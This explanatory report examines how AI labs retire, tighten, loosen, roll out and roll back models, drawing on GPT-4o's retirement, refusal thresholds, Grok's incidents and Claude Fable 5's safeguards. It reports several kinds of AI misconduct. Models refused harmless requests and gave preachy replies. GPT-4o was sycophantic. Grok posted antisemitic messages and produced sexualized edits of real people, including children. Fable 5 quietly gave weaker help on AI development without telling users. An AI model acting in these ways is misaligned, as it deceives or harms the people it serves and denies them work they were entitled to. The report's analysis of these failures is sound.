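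Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested part of this explanation in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotional conversations, including one with a lonely retiree and another with a person having panic attacks, and ran each five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the empathy of every reply from 1 to 10. The averages were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant. Given the spread of the scores, it is very unlikely that GPT-4o was ahead by more than about 0.1 points.

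The change may still have been real. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, but not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in 2025 or GPT-5.2, the main model when GPT-4o was retired. They used the programming interface instead of the ChatGPT app, with a system prompt that told all three models to "be warm", which may have removed the difference that users noticed. The scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room to distinguish a good reply from a moving one. A tool made by Michael Keeman's company scored the replies, and nobody had yet checked it against human experts.

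The scores also measured how well a reply recognized and validated feelings. Users may have missed something else, such as playfulness, long replies or agreement. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, and someone used to constant agreement might easily describe GPT-5 as cold.

Keeman and Keeman suggest another possibility. GPT-4o's scores varied more from one conversation to the next, so it may have produced more of the exceptional moments that people remember. But o4-mini's empathy varied even more, and no comparable movement formed to save it. They reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which may be true, but they did not test the idea on people.

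#### A particular companion

Many users said they missed one specific companion, not warmth in general. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts described a relationship with the model. Some users had named it, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

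If the companion is inseparable from the model, a friendlier replacement doesn't bring it back. OpenAI also couldn't have rebuilt the original model exactly. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* cites an OpenAI developer who explained that a model's personality changes with every training run, partly by chance.

For some users, at least part of a companion can move to a new model. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, describes people who try to preserve a companion through model updates by giving ChatGPT instructions on how to behave. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) find that users' reactions depend on how human the companion seems to them, how much agency they think it has, and whether the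 ending seems final.

Psychologists disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with them, but conclude that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. This is a reason not to assume that everyone who protested was dependent on GPT-4o. The distinction matters less for predicting protest, because people can grieve for something without meeting a clinical definition of attachment.

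#### Choice

Lai thinks the loss of choice turned private disappointment into a movement. Among posts that mentioned the loss of choice in any way, 28% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made such claims. Complaints about losing a friend were about equally common whether or not the post mentioned choice.

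The link between choice and rights comes partly from wording. Lai identified both with lists of words and phrases, and someone who writes that OpenAI took away their choice is already close to claiming a right. The posts also can't show what those users would have done if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o in the menu.

The companion experiment gives better evidence that choice matters. When people imagined that their companion had turned cold, an option to go back reduced mourning from 51 to 39 points. Mourning was only 16 points among people who had the same option but whose companion had not changed. However, going back restores both the user's control and the old companion, so the experiment can't show which people valued.

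#### Work

About 13% of the posts in Lai's study described GPT-4o as part of the user's work, including 6% that also described a relationship. One person called the model a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Such users had spent months learning which prompts worked, and even a better model could make that knowledge useless.

These percentages don't show which loss was most common among ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a hashtag that called for GPT-4o's return, and about two-thirds of the posts expressed neither kind of dependence. People whose work had suffered may have complained elsewhere or switched to a competitor.

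The different losses probably affected different people, and some people suffered several at once. Later events help to distinguish these losses. By February 2026 OpenAI had made its models warmer, added settings for tone and given paying users six more months with GPT-4o. Most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, so these changes may have been enough for many people who had missed a friendly manner or needed time to adapt their work. A lack of warmth or time is a weaker explanation for the protests that continued. Many of the remaining protesters were most plausibly grieving the loss of a particular companion.

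### What could a lab have measured beforehand?

A lab could have asked people how they would feel, but a standard customer survey about satisfaction or disappointment might have missed their grief. In the survey of Replika users, people expected to be as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing their companion, with both scoring 75. Their answers differed only on the questions about mourning.

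An article from Harvard lists four signs of attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, feeling distress when separated from them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to face the world. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. A lab could ask about each sign before it retires a model.

If one user in a thousand is strongly attached, a random survey of 10,000 users would still reach only about ten of them. The lab would have to survey extra people who use the model heavily or for personal conversations, then adjust the results to represent all users. It would also need to survey people in several languages. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions to the switch, found a high rate of attachment in the Japanese posts.

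People's behavior can be more informative than their predictions, but only if they have a real choice. Before August 2025, someone might have used GPT-4o because they loved it or because they had never opened the model menu. OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default, left GPT-4o available and watched who switched back. It could then have interviewed those people before setting a retirement date. OpenAI did monitor GPT-4o's use in this way, but only after the protest forced it to bring the model back.

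A lab could also ask volunteers to go without a model for a few days. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes a diary study in which office workers and other professionals temporarily stopped using language models. Some found they could no longer do parts of their jobs alone. One said they would not have joined if they had needed to code during the study.

To test a model update, the lab should take away only the old model and let volunteers use the new one. Otherwise it would measure how much people depend on AI in general. The test would be most useful for predicting how the update would disrupt people's work. It would probably underestimate grief, because volunteers know the old model is coming back and people who are very attached to it may refuse to take part. A lab also should not take an AI companion away from someone in crisis for this test.

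Together, these methods could have shown OpenAI that a small group of users would take the removal of GPT-4o very badly. That was enough to justify keeping the model available at launch, even though none of the methods would have predicted the exact size of the protest.

### Grief and the risk of keeping the model

Users' distress at losing a model is not by itself a reason to keep it forever. Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-5 in Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations about delusions.

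Keeman and Keeman's results are consistent with this. In one scripted conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm became acutely distressed. GPT-4o's average score for recognizing a crisis fell to 3.6 out of 10 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.6 for the safety of its advice, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o. These results come from only five runs of each conversation and have the same weaknesses as the empathy scores.

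Some people may also have benefited from GPT-4o. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated or neurodivergent people practice social skills. She also said those who relied on it for support could grieve as they would for a friend.

The harm from removing a model is more visible than the harm from keeping a risky one. People who lose a companion can post about it, and thousands did. People in crisis may never realize that the model missed the signs, and someone whose delusion it encourages may be grateful. A lab that weighs these harms by the number of complaints will therefore tend to keep a risky model for too long. *The GPT-4o Shock* points out that users' attachment also makes a model harder to retire.

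Removing a model and keeping it may also harm the same people. Someone who talks to GPT-4o every night about their loneliness has more to lose if the model is removed, but is also more exposed to its flattery if it stays. Altman said "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. With 700 million weekly users, even a tenth of 1% would be 700,000 people.

On this evidence, OpenAI had good reason to move people away from GPT-4o, but much less reason to do it overnight. People had been using the model for more than a year, and nothing suggests that it had become more dangerous in August 2025. OpenAI also sold access to it for the next six months, which it should not have done if it considered the model too dangerous to keep for even a few more weeks.

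Restricting GPT-4o to subscribers reduced the number of people exposed to it, but it divided users by whether they could pay, which has little to do with who would grieve most or who was most at risk. When OpenAI announced the model's retirement in January 2026, it did not mention those risks either. It cited the improvements to newer models, the low use of GPT-4o and its wish to focus on the models most people used.

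## What happens when a lab makes a model refuse more or less?

When a lab makes a model decline requests it used to answer, users lose something even though the model is still available. A lab can also make a model answer requests it used to decline. Both kinds of update have led to public apologies, but they upset different people, including some who never used the chatbot.

### Two errors and one threshold

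A model can make the mistake of refusing a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, or of answering a harmful one. Engineers call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative.

Labs often leave part of the decision to a classifier that gives each request a risk score. The system refuses everything above a threshold. Here are some invented counts for 10,000 questions about chemicals, 100 of them from people planning harm:

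| Threshold | Harmless questions refused (of 9,900) | Harmful questions answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 40 |
| Middle | 300 | 15 |
| Strict | 1,500 | 3 |

Moving from loose to middle prevents 25 harmful answers and adds 250 needless refusals, or 10 for each harmful answer prevented. Moving from middle to strict prevents 12 more harmful answers and adds 1,200 needless refusals, or 100 for each one prevented. The lab should take the second step only if it thinks a harmful answer is at least 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but hard to believe for a rude joke.

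At the strict setting, the system catches 97% of harmful questions, but 94% of its refusals go to people with harmless questions, because harmless questions are so much more common. Those users could fairly complain that nearly all of the system's refusals are unjustified.

In June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards for Claude Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests. It accepted this because it considered the model's skills in biology and cybersecurity dangerous in the wrong hands. When a classifier flagged a request in those fields, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. This fallback makes each false positive less of a problem, since the user still gets some help. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes justified fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many were mistakes.

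Biology had the strictest setting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

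A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests and also miss fewer harmful ones, while changing the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other. Anthropic's update seems to have both improved the classifier and changed its threshold. The company says the classifier now distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones more finely, but it also shows the boundary moving to let more through. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't say how many it misses.

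Stopping more misuse can also affect legitimate users. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

### Answering within safe limits

With a refusal threshold, a model either answers a request fully or refuses it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this fails when a person's intent is unclear. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the electrical details of igniting a material common in fireworks. The model answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering exercise but refused outright when it was worded as "tell me how", although both versions asked for the same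 information.

OpenAI's alternative, which it used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In reinforcement learning, it earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or if it serves the user's wider goals, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach them.

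Suppose the reward for a response is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score. A full answer to a risky question that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 gets 0.1, and a general explanation that scores 0.5 and 1 gets 0.5, so training favors the explanation. If the reward were a weighted sum of the two scores instead, a dangerous answer could make up for its low safety score by being very helpful.

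There is still a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. An answer that breaks the rules slightly might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Multiplying these gives a reward of 0.63, which would be higher than the reward for the fully safe explanation. The lab still has to decide how heavily to penalize small violations, and that decision now affects how much detail the model gives.

OpenAI also changed its rules on wrongdoing, which had required the model to refuse anything that resembled advice on committing a crime. The test is now whether an answer would make the crime materially easier, so the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms.

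Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a pair of otherwise similar experimental models, and then compared o3 with GPT-5's reasoning version. Human reviewers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behavior:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental pair | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
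| Experimental pair | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The experimental pair is better evidence for the method than GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. Automated graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 prompts. The new method also made failures less serious. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

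Automated graders scored helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, and the largest gain, more than one point, was on malicious prompts. But a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals. The experimental model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

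*ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more constructive, which might make them less annoying, but it doesn't change which requests the model refuses.

None of the reviewers in OpenAI's study had asked the questions themselves. Someone comparing two replies to another person's question may like a careful list of alternatives that would annoy the person who just wanted an answer.

### When labs tightened

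#### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with a limited group of users in February 2023. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies that didn't fit its intended tone. One reason was that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions.

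The company then limited everyone to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. This limit stops every long conversation, whatever it is about. To explain why few people would mind, Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of testers found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is a poor measure of the limit's effect, because many conversations shorter than 50 messages would also have reached the 5-turn limit.

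Users objected at once. Within days, Microsoft said that many wanted longer chats back, and that it had limited chat length because of "a handful of cases". It also said that it was testing in public because its internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions.

Microsoft raised the limit to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company planned to raise the daily limit to 100. By late March it allowed 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The new session limit was above the 15 turns at which problems had appeared, so by then Microsoft had either improved the model or decided to accept more risk.

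#### Gemini's images of people

In 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to create images of people three weeks after launching it. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent and sexual images and to show a range of people when a user asked for a group such as football players. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google explained that the tuning hadn't accounted for requests where a range made no sense, such as historical scenes. It said the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

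Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not describe the testing done before its original launch. The failure suggests that this testing lacked prompts like "a white veterinarian with a dog", a request Raghavan said Gemini should simply have followed. Checking that "a football player" produces varied people doesn't show how the model handles such requests. A lab that tightens a model also needs to test prompts that resemble the problem cases but deserve a plain answer.

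#### Routing sensitive chats

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, quoted by Willison (2025), said the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He said OpenAI had started testing the router, which means users were part of the test.

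The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented such routing as a protection for moments of acute distress. Sensitive and emotional topics include much more than those moments. For example, the woman whose sister had stopped answering before the wedding was writing about something emotional, but she was in no danger.

Many people experienced the router as a restriction, even though it didn't necessarily refuse anything. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users could not turn it off or easily see when it acted, and one complained of "silent overrides". Others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, although many users and experts welcomed the protection, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

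In a more serious complaint, posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a user wrote that ChatGPT had twice saved their life. They said that now, when they confided in it, it switched and gave them the numbers of crisis lines they had already tried and found cold. They dated the change to "August or September", so the release of GPT-5 may have contributed as well as the router.

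This account fits a concern among clinicians, though one person's experience can't show that the router did harm overall. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compares a sudden refusal in a crisis to a psychotherapist walking out. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, and unplanned disconnections can interrupt a crisis line's work. Morrin acknowledges that therapy and chatbots differ, so this doesn't prove any chatbot rule harmful, and proposes supervised experiments comparing ways to end a conversation.

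OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant with clinicians' help and, in October, began sending these messages to it instead. People got quicker answers, but those who had complained about losing their choice of model still couldn't choose which one answered.

#### Preachy answers

In its January 2026 post announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Users had told the company that GPT-5.2 Instant, the default model, sometimes declined questions it could safely answer.

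OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) illustrates the problem with a request for help calculating an arrow's path in "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant first says that it can't help anyone hit a real target at long range, then offers calculations with fictional numbers, help with a story and a discussion of safety. GPT-5.3 Instant, released that March, asks about the bow and the distance and starts calculating.

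The first reply includes a limit, a reason and some alternatives, as a safe completion does. OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to safe-completion training, but that training could plausibly encourage such replies because it rewards indirect help. Its tests might also have missed them. On the scale Yuan and colleagues' graders used, concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal earn 3 out of 4, so the archery reply could have scored well.

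OpenAI said that problems of tone and relevance don't always show up in benchmarks. Its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but only an example for refusals. Without knowing how often the model refuses safe questions and how often it answers harmful ones, an outsider can't tell whether it judges risky questions better or just refuses less.

#### Gemini again

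Complaints about refusals continued in the summer of 2026. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) wrote that recent Claude models often treated his questions as more sinister than they were. In late August, an update to the Gemini app appeared to tighten its filters, although the release notes listed only "the latest advances from our models".

*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports users' complaints that the Gemini app had started blocking ordinary creative writing and had called a question about converting a document to Markdown (a simple text format) a security risk. The app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The AI Downside is a blog devoted to criticizing AI, and reviews and forum posts are poor evidence of how common a problem is.

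The blog also cites an August 9 report that Gemini's filters blocked harmless creative work while missing explicit images. The report came more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show what the update changed. A filter that reacts to individual words can make both errors at once, because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless sentences but still misses a carefully worded harmful one.

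### When labs loosened

#### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that publicly answers posts on the social network X. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On July 8, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler.

xAI traced the behavior to a code update on the night of July 7, which added outdated instructions to Grok's existing ones. These told the chatbot to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post", Dataconomy reports. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new system prompt.

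Musk gave a somewhat different explanation in a post quoted by Maginative. He said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He added that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both excessive political correctness and "MechaHitler", a name Grok had given itself. Both explanations can be right, since an instruction to match a hateful post does more damage if the model has learned to write hatefully.

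xAI's instruction resembles earlier mistakes. Bing went wrong partly by reflecting its users' tone, and the GPT-4o prompt that OpenAI replaced in April 2025 reportedly included an instruction to match the user's vibe. A lab could catch this kind of failure by replaying real posts, including hateful ones, through the whole updated system, since testing the model alone would have missed xAI's error.

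It isn't clear whether xAI ran any such test. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked what evaluation the company had done and whether it had seen any warning signs. They also asked about Grok's Holocaust denial that May. xAI had blamed an unauthorized change and promised that nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompts without review.

#### Edited images of real people

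Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them sexually suggestive or nude. xAI offered a permissive "spicy" mode for images, but has said little about how it tested the feature against such requests.

Its first reply to journalists was "legacy media lies", according to PBS. After an international backlash, X said in January that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. It also restricted image creation to paying subscribers so it could identify people who broke the rules. It blocked users from generating such images at all in countries where they are illegal, DW reports.

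The Washington Times (2026) noted that, according to several reports, people could still make these edits after a fix was announced. Charging for the feature was also a weak protection. It makes abusers easier to trace but doesn't help victims whose pictures have already spread.

### Who notices each error

Users who get a needless refusal notice it immediately, because they know their question was innocent, and they can post a screenshot. Users who get a harmful answer often don't complain, and the victim may be someone else, such as the women and girls whose images Grok edited at other people's request.

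An A/B test compares groups of users, so it misses harm to people outside those groups. If someone asks for a degrading picture of a classmate and gets it, the test will count a satisfied user and miss the harm to the classmate. Allowing such requests can therefore raise ratings and return visits even if the total harm is enormous. The lab has to look for harm to outsiders separately, by examining what people ask for and by making it easy for non-users to report abuse.

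Permissive answers can still cause outrage quickly if they are public. Grok's antisemitic posts appeared on X, where anyone could read them, and xAI shut the chatbot down within a day. If Grok had written the same things in private chats, some users might have objected, but those who agreed with it would have had no reason to complain.

Besides the visible fallbacks in Fable 5, Anthropic took the unusual step of having the model quietly give weaker help with developing advanced AI. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, where it estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash within hours of the launch centered on that paragraph, not on the visible fallbacks.

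Anthropic said at launch that it expected some frustration when harmless requests triggered a fallback, but it seems not to have foreseen how people would react to being misled. Critics argued that a tool should either do what they ask or tell them it won't. Even people who never worked on AI models could wonder whether a poor answer was accidental or deliberate.

Anthropic said it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer. A hidden safeguard can also be narrower and produce fewer false positives, according to the company's statement, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic called hiding the limit "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and made the fallbacks visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

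If Anthropic had counted only false positives, it would have preferred the hidden version. But hiding a restriction makes its errors harder to find, because people can't report a mistaken refusal they don't know about.

This also gives a lab some reason to start strict when a harmful answer could be catastrophic. Users will point out mistaken refusals, as biologists could with Fable 5, and the lab can loosen the model step by step, but if the model allows too much, the lab may find out only from the people harmed. For everyday questions about archery or family quarrels, the possible harm is much smaller, and a strict start mostly denies users help they should have had.

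Complaints can undercount needless refusals, because people who give up after a refusal may never report it, and someone turned away in a crisis may be in no state to complain. To compare needless refusals fairly with answers the model should have refused to give, a lab would have to count both in the same sample of real requests, then follow up with some of the people the model refused.

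## How do labs stage a release and undo a bad one?

When a lab can't predict exactly how people will react to an update, it can limit how many users a bad one reaches. In a staged rollout, the lab releases the update to a growing share of users and checks the results before each increase. If the results are bad, it can stop the rollout or return users to an earlier version (a rollback).

### From staff to everyone

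Labs keep most of their rollout plans private, but a cautious plan might look like this:

| Who gets the update | When the lab stops |
|---|---|
| Staff | Someone finds a serious fault |
| Volunteers from among ordinary users | Several people independently describe the same problem |
| A random 0.1% of users | Harmful or sycophantic replies are clearly more common than on the old version |
| 1%, then 10% | The lab can't rule out an increase larger than a limit it set in advance |
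| Everyone except a small holdout group | Delayed harm appears in the comparison with the holdout group |

Staff and volunteers can spot odd behavior, but they are too few and too unusual for a statistical comparison. Random shares of users make one possible. Nearly everyone else is still on the old version, so almost all the noise comes from the group with the new one. The smallest change that the lab has an 80% chance of detecting is then about

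δ = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the usual rate and n is the number of people on the new version.

Take a service with 1 billion weekly users, the figure in OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose that one user in 50 rates an answer, that half of those ratings are thumbs-up, and that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated. The last column assumes that the update raises the number of such cases by 20%:

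| Users on the new version | Detectable change in thumbs-up rate | Detectable rise in signs of psychosis or mania | Extra cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (0.01%) | 3.1 points | 33% | 14 |
| 1 million (0.1%) | 1.0 point | 11% | 140 |
| 10 million (1%) | 0.3 points | 3% | 1,400 |
| 100 million (10%) | 0.1 points | 1% | 14,000 |
| Everyone | No comparison group | No comparison group | 140,000 |

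The lab could detect the 20% rise at the 0.1% stage, after about 140 extra cases. The table assumes the lab identifies every case correctly, but a million users would be just about enough even with the imperfect classifier described earlier.

An update may be unsafe even if the lab finds no difference. Suppose the lab won't accept a rise of more than 5%. At the 0.1% stage, the margin of error is about 7% either way, so a rise of more than 5% would be possible even if the measured difference were zero. At the 1% stage, the margin is about 2%, so a result near zero would be good enough to continue.

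A lab that checks its dashboard every day also has to allow for the repeated checks. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, a harmless update has a 5% chance of looking significantly different in a single check, but about a 19% chance of doing so at least once in ten evenly spaced checks. Raising the threshold to about 2.56 brings the overall chance back to 5%. The lab may keep the lower threshold for pausing a rollout, because a needless pause delays the release by only a few days.

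All of these checks can miss delayed harms. Suppose a lab keeps an update at 0.1% of users for three days, at 1% for three days and at 10% for a week, then releases it to everyone. A harm that takes four weeks of use to develop will first appear around day 28, when everyone has had the update for two weeks. Larger test groups would not reveal the harm sooner, because it would still take four weeks to develop. To catch it before the full release, the lab would have to keep the update at a small share of users for a month or more. Few labs would do that for every change, but labs could do it for updates that affect warmth or agreeableness.

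OpenAI often staggers its releases by subscription. Its *ChatGPT release notes* record that GPT-6 began reaching paying users on October 7, 2026, and free users the next day. This order may help the company manage demand, but it is a weak test of user reactions because paying users aren't a random sample and one day leaves little time to learn from them. Paying users also got GPT-6 Sol, while free users got GPT-6 Luna, so even a month with the first group would not have shown how people would react to Luna. OpenAI may have run random tests before that date, but the notes don't describe any.

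Limited previews, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), can show whether protections against misuse work, but like other early-access programs, they can't show how the public will react to a model's manner.

### What sets off a rollback

Labs have reversed changes for quite different reasons, and some reversals took much longer than others:

| Change | What prompted the reversal | Time until reversal |
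|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Public complaints, usage and feedback | 4 days |
| New version of o4-mini, June 2025 | Automated monitoring | Less than a week |
| Claude Code thinks less by default, March 2026 | Complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code bug that discards earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Complaints | 15 days |
| Instruction telling Claude Code to be brief, April 2026 | Broader tests during an investigation of complaints | 4 days |

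The rollback of o4-mini is the clearest public case of monitoring detecting a problem with a release. OpenAI meant the new version to improve the length of answers, but monitoring found an increase in flagged content, which a test of answer length would have missed.

OpenAI didn't disclose what kind of content its software had flagged, how large the increase was or how many people had the new version. The monitoring was also no faster than the public had been with GPT-4o that April. But it can catch problems that users have no reason to report, such as harmful answers they wanted, if someone has built it to look for them.

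The three problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, show how hard complaints can be to interpret. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic first lowered the tool's default thinking effort from high to medium because long delays sometimes made it seem frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic eventually concluded that this was the wrong trade-off.

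While that change was in place, Anthropic released another that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff.

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments had also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, which would make the staff stage a better test.

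The instruction to be brief set a limit of 100 words on Claude's final answers unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction. It now plans to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promises gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which it watches a change before going further.

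Google's closest equivalent is its 2024 explanation of what went wrong with Gemini's images of people. Google could pause image creation while leaving the rest of the chatbot running, an option labs don't have when the fault is in how the model talks.

### Why rollbacks are difficult

To bring back an old model, a lab needs enough computers running it, whereas a company can often remove an ordinary feature, such as a button, by changing one setting. Switching back is easy early in a rollout, when returning 10% of users to the old model adds only 11% to its load. Once 90% of users have the new model, returning them increases the old model's load tenfold, and the lab has to reassign computers without interrupting the service.

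A technical fault at launch can also mislead a lab about whether it needs a rollback. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, the system that chose a model for each message broke for part of a day, and Altman wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). So some of the early complaints were about a fault that OpenAI could repair without bringing back an old model.

Memory can preserve the effects of a bad version after a rollback. If a sycophantic model saved a note that a user is a misunderstood genius, the restored model may draw on that note in later chats. Flattering replies also remain in old conversations, and a model that reads them may keep flattering the user. The lab could delete every note saved during the bad release, but users would lose the useful ones as well.

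People also adapt to a new version. Someone who wrote instructions to tone down an effusive model may find the restored older version curt, and someone who liked the new manner will miss it. The older version lacks the newer one's improvements and has its own faults, as the restored GPT-4o did.

Changing the system prompt avoids some of these difficulties. The lab can do it quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, while keeping the model's other improvements and using the same computers. But a new prompt doesn't remove the tendency the model learned in training, and a short instruction can have effects far beyond its purpose, as Anthropic's word limit did. The instruction may also work badly with the next model. Anthropic now tells its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they were written for.

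A patch is therefore a sensible first response when users are at risk. If the behavior comes from training, the lab will usually still have to replace or retrain the model.

### Notice, old versions and settings

A lab can also make a change easier to accept by describing it in release notes, but it can't always say exactly what changed. In August 2024, OpenAI said users tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that the company couldn't specify exactly how the answers differed. It called measuring and communicating such differences an area of research in itself.

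Labs can also set a sunset period, during which the old model remains available. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default that month, paying users could keep using its predecessor for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

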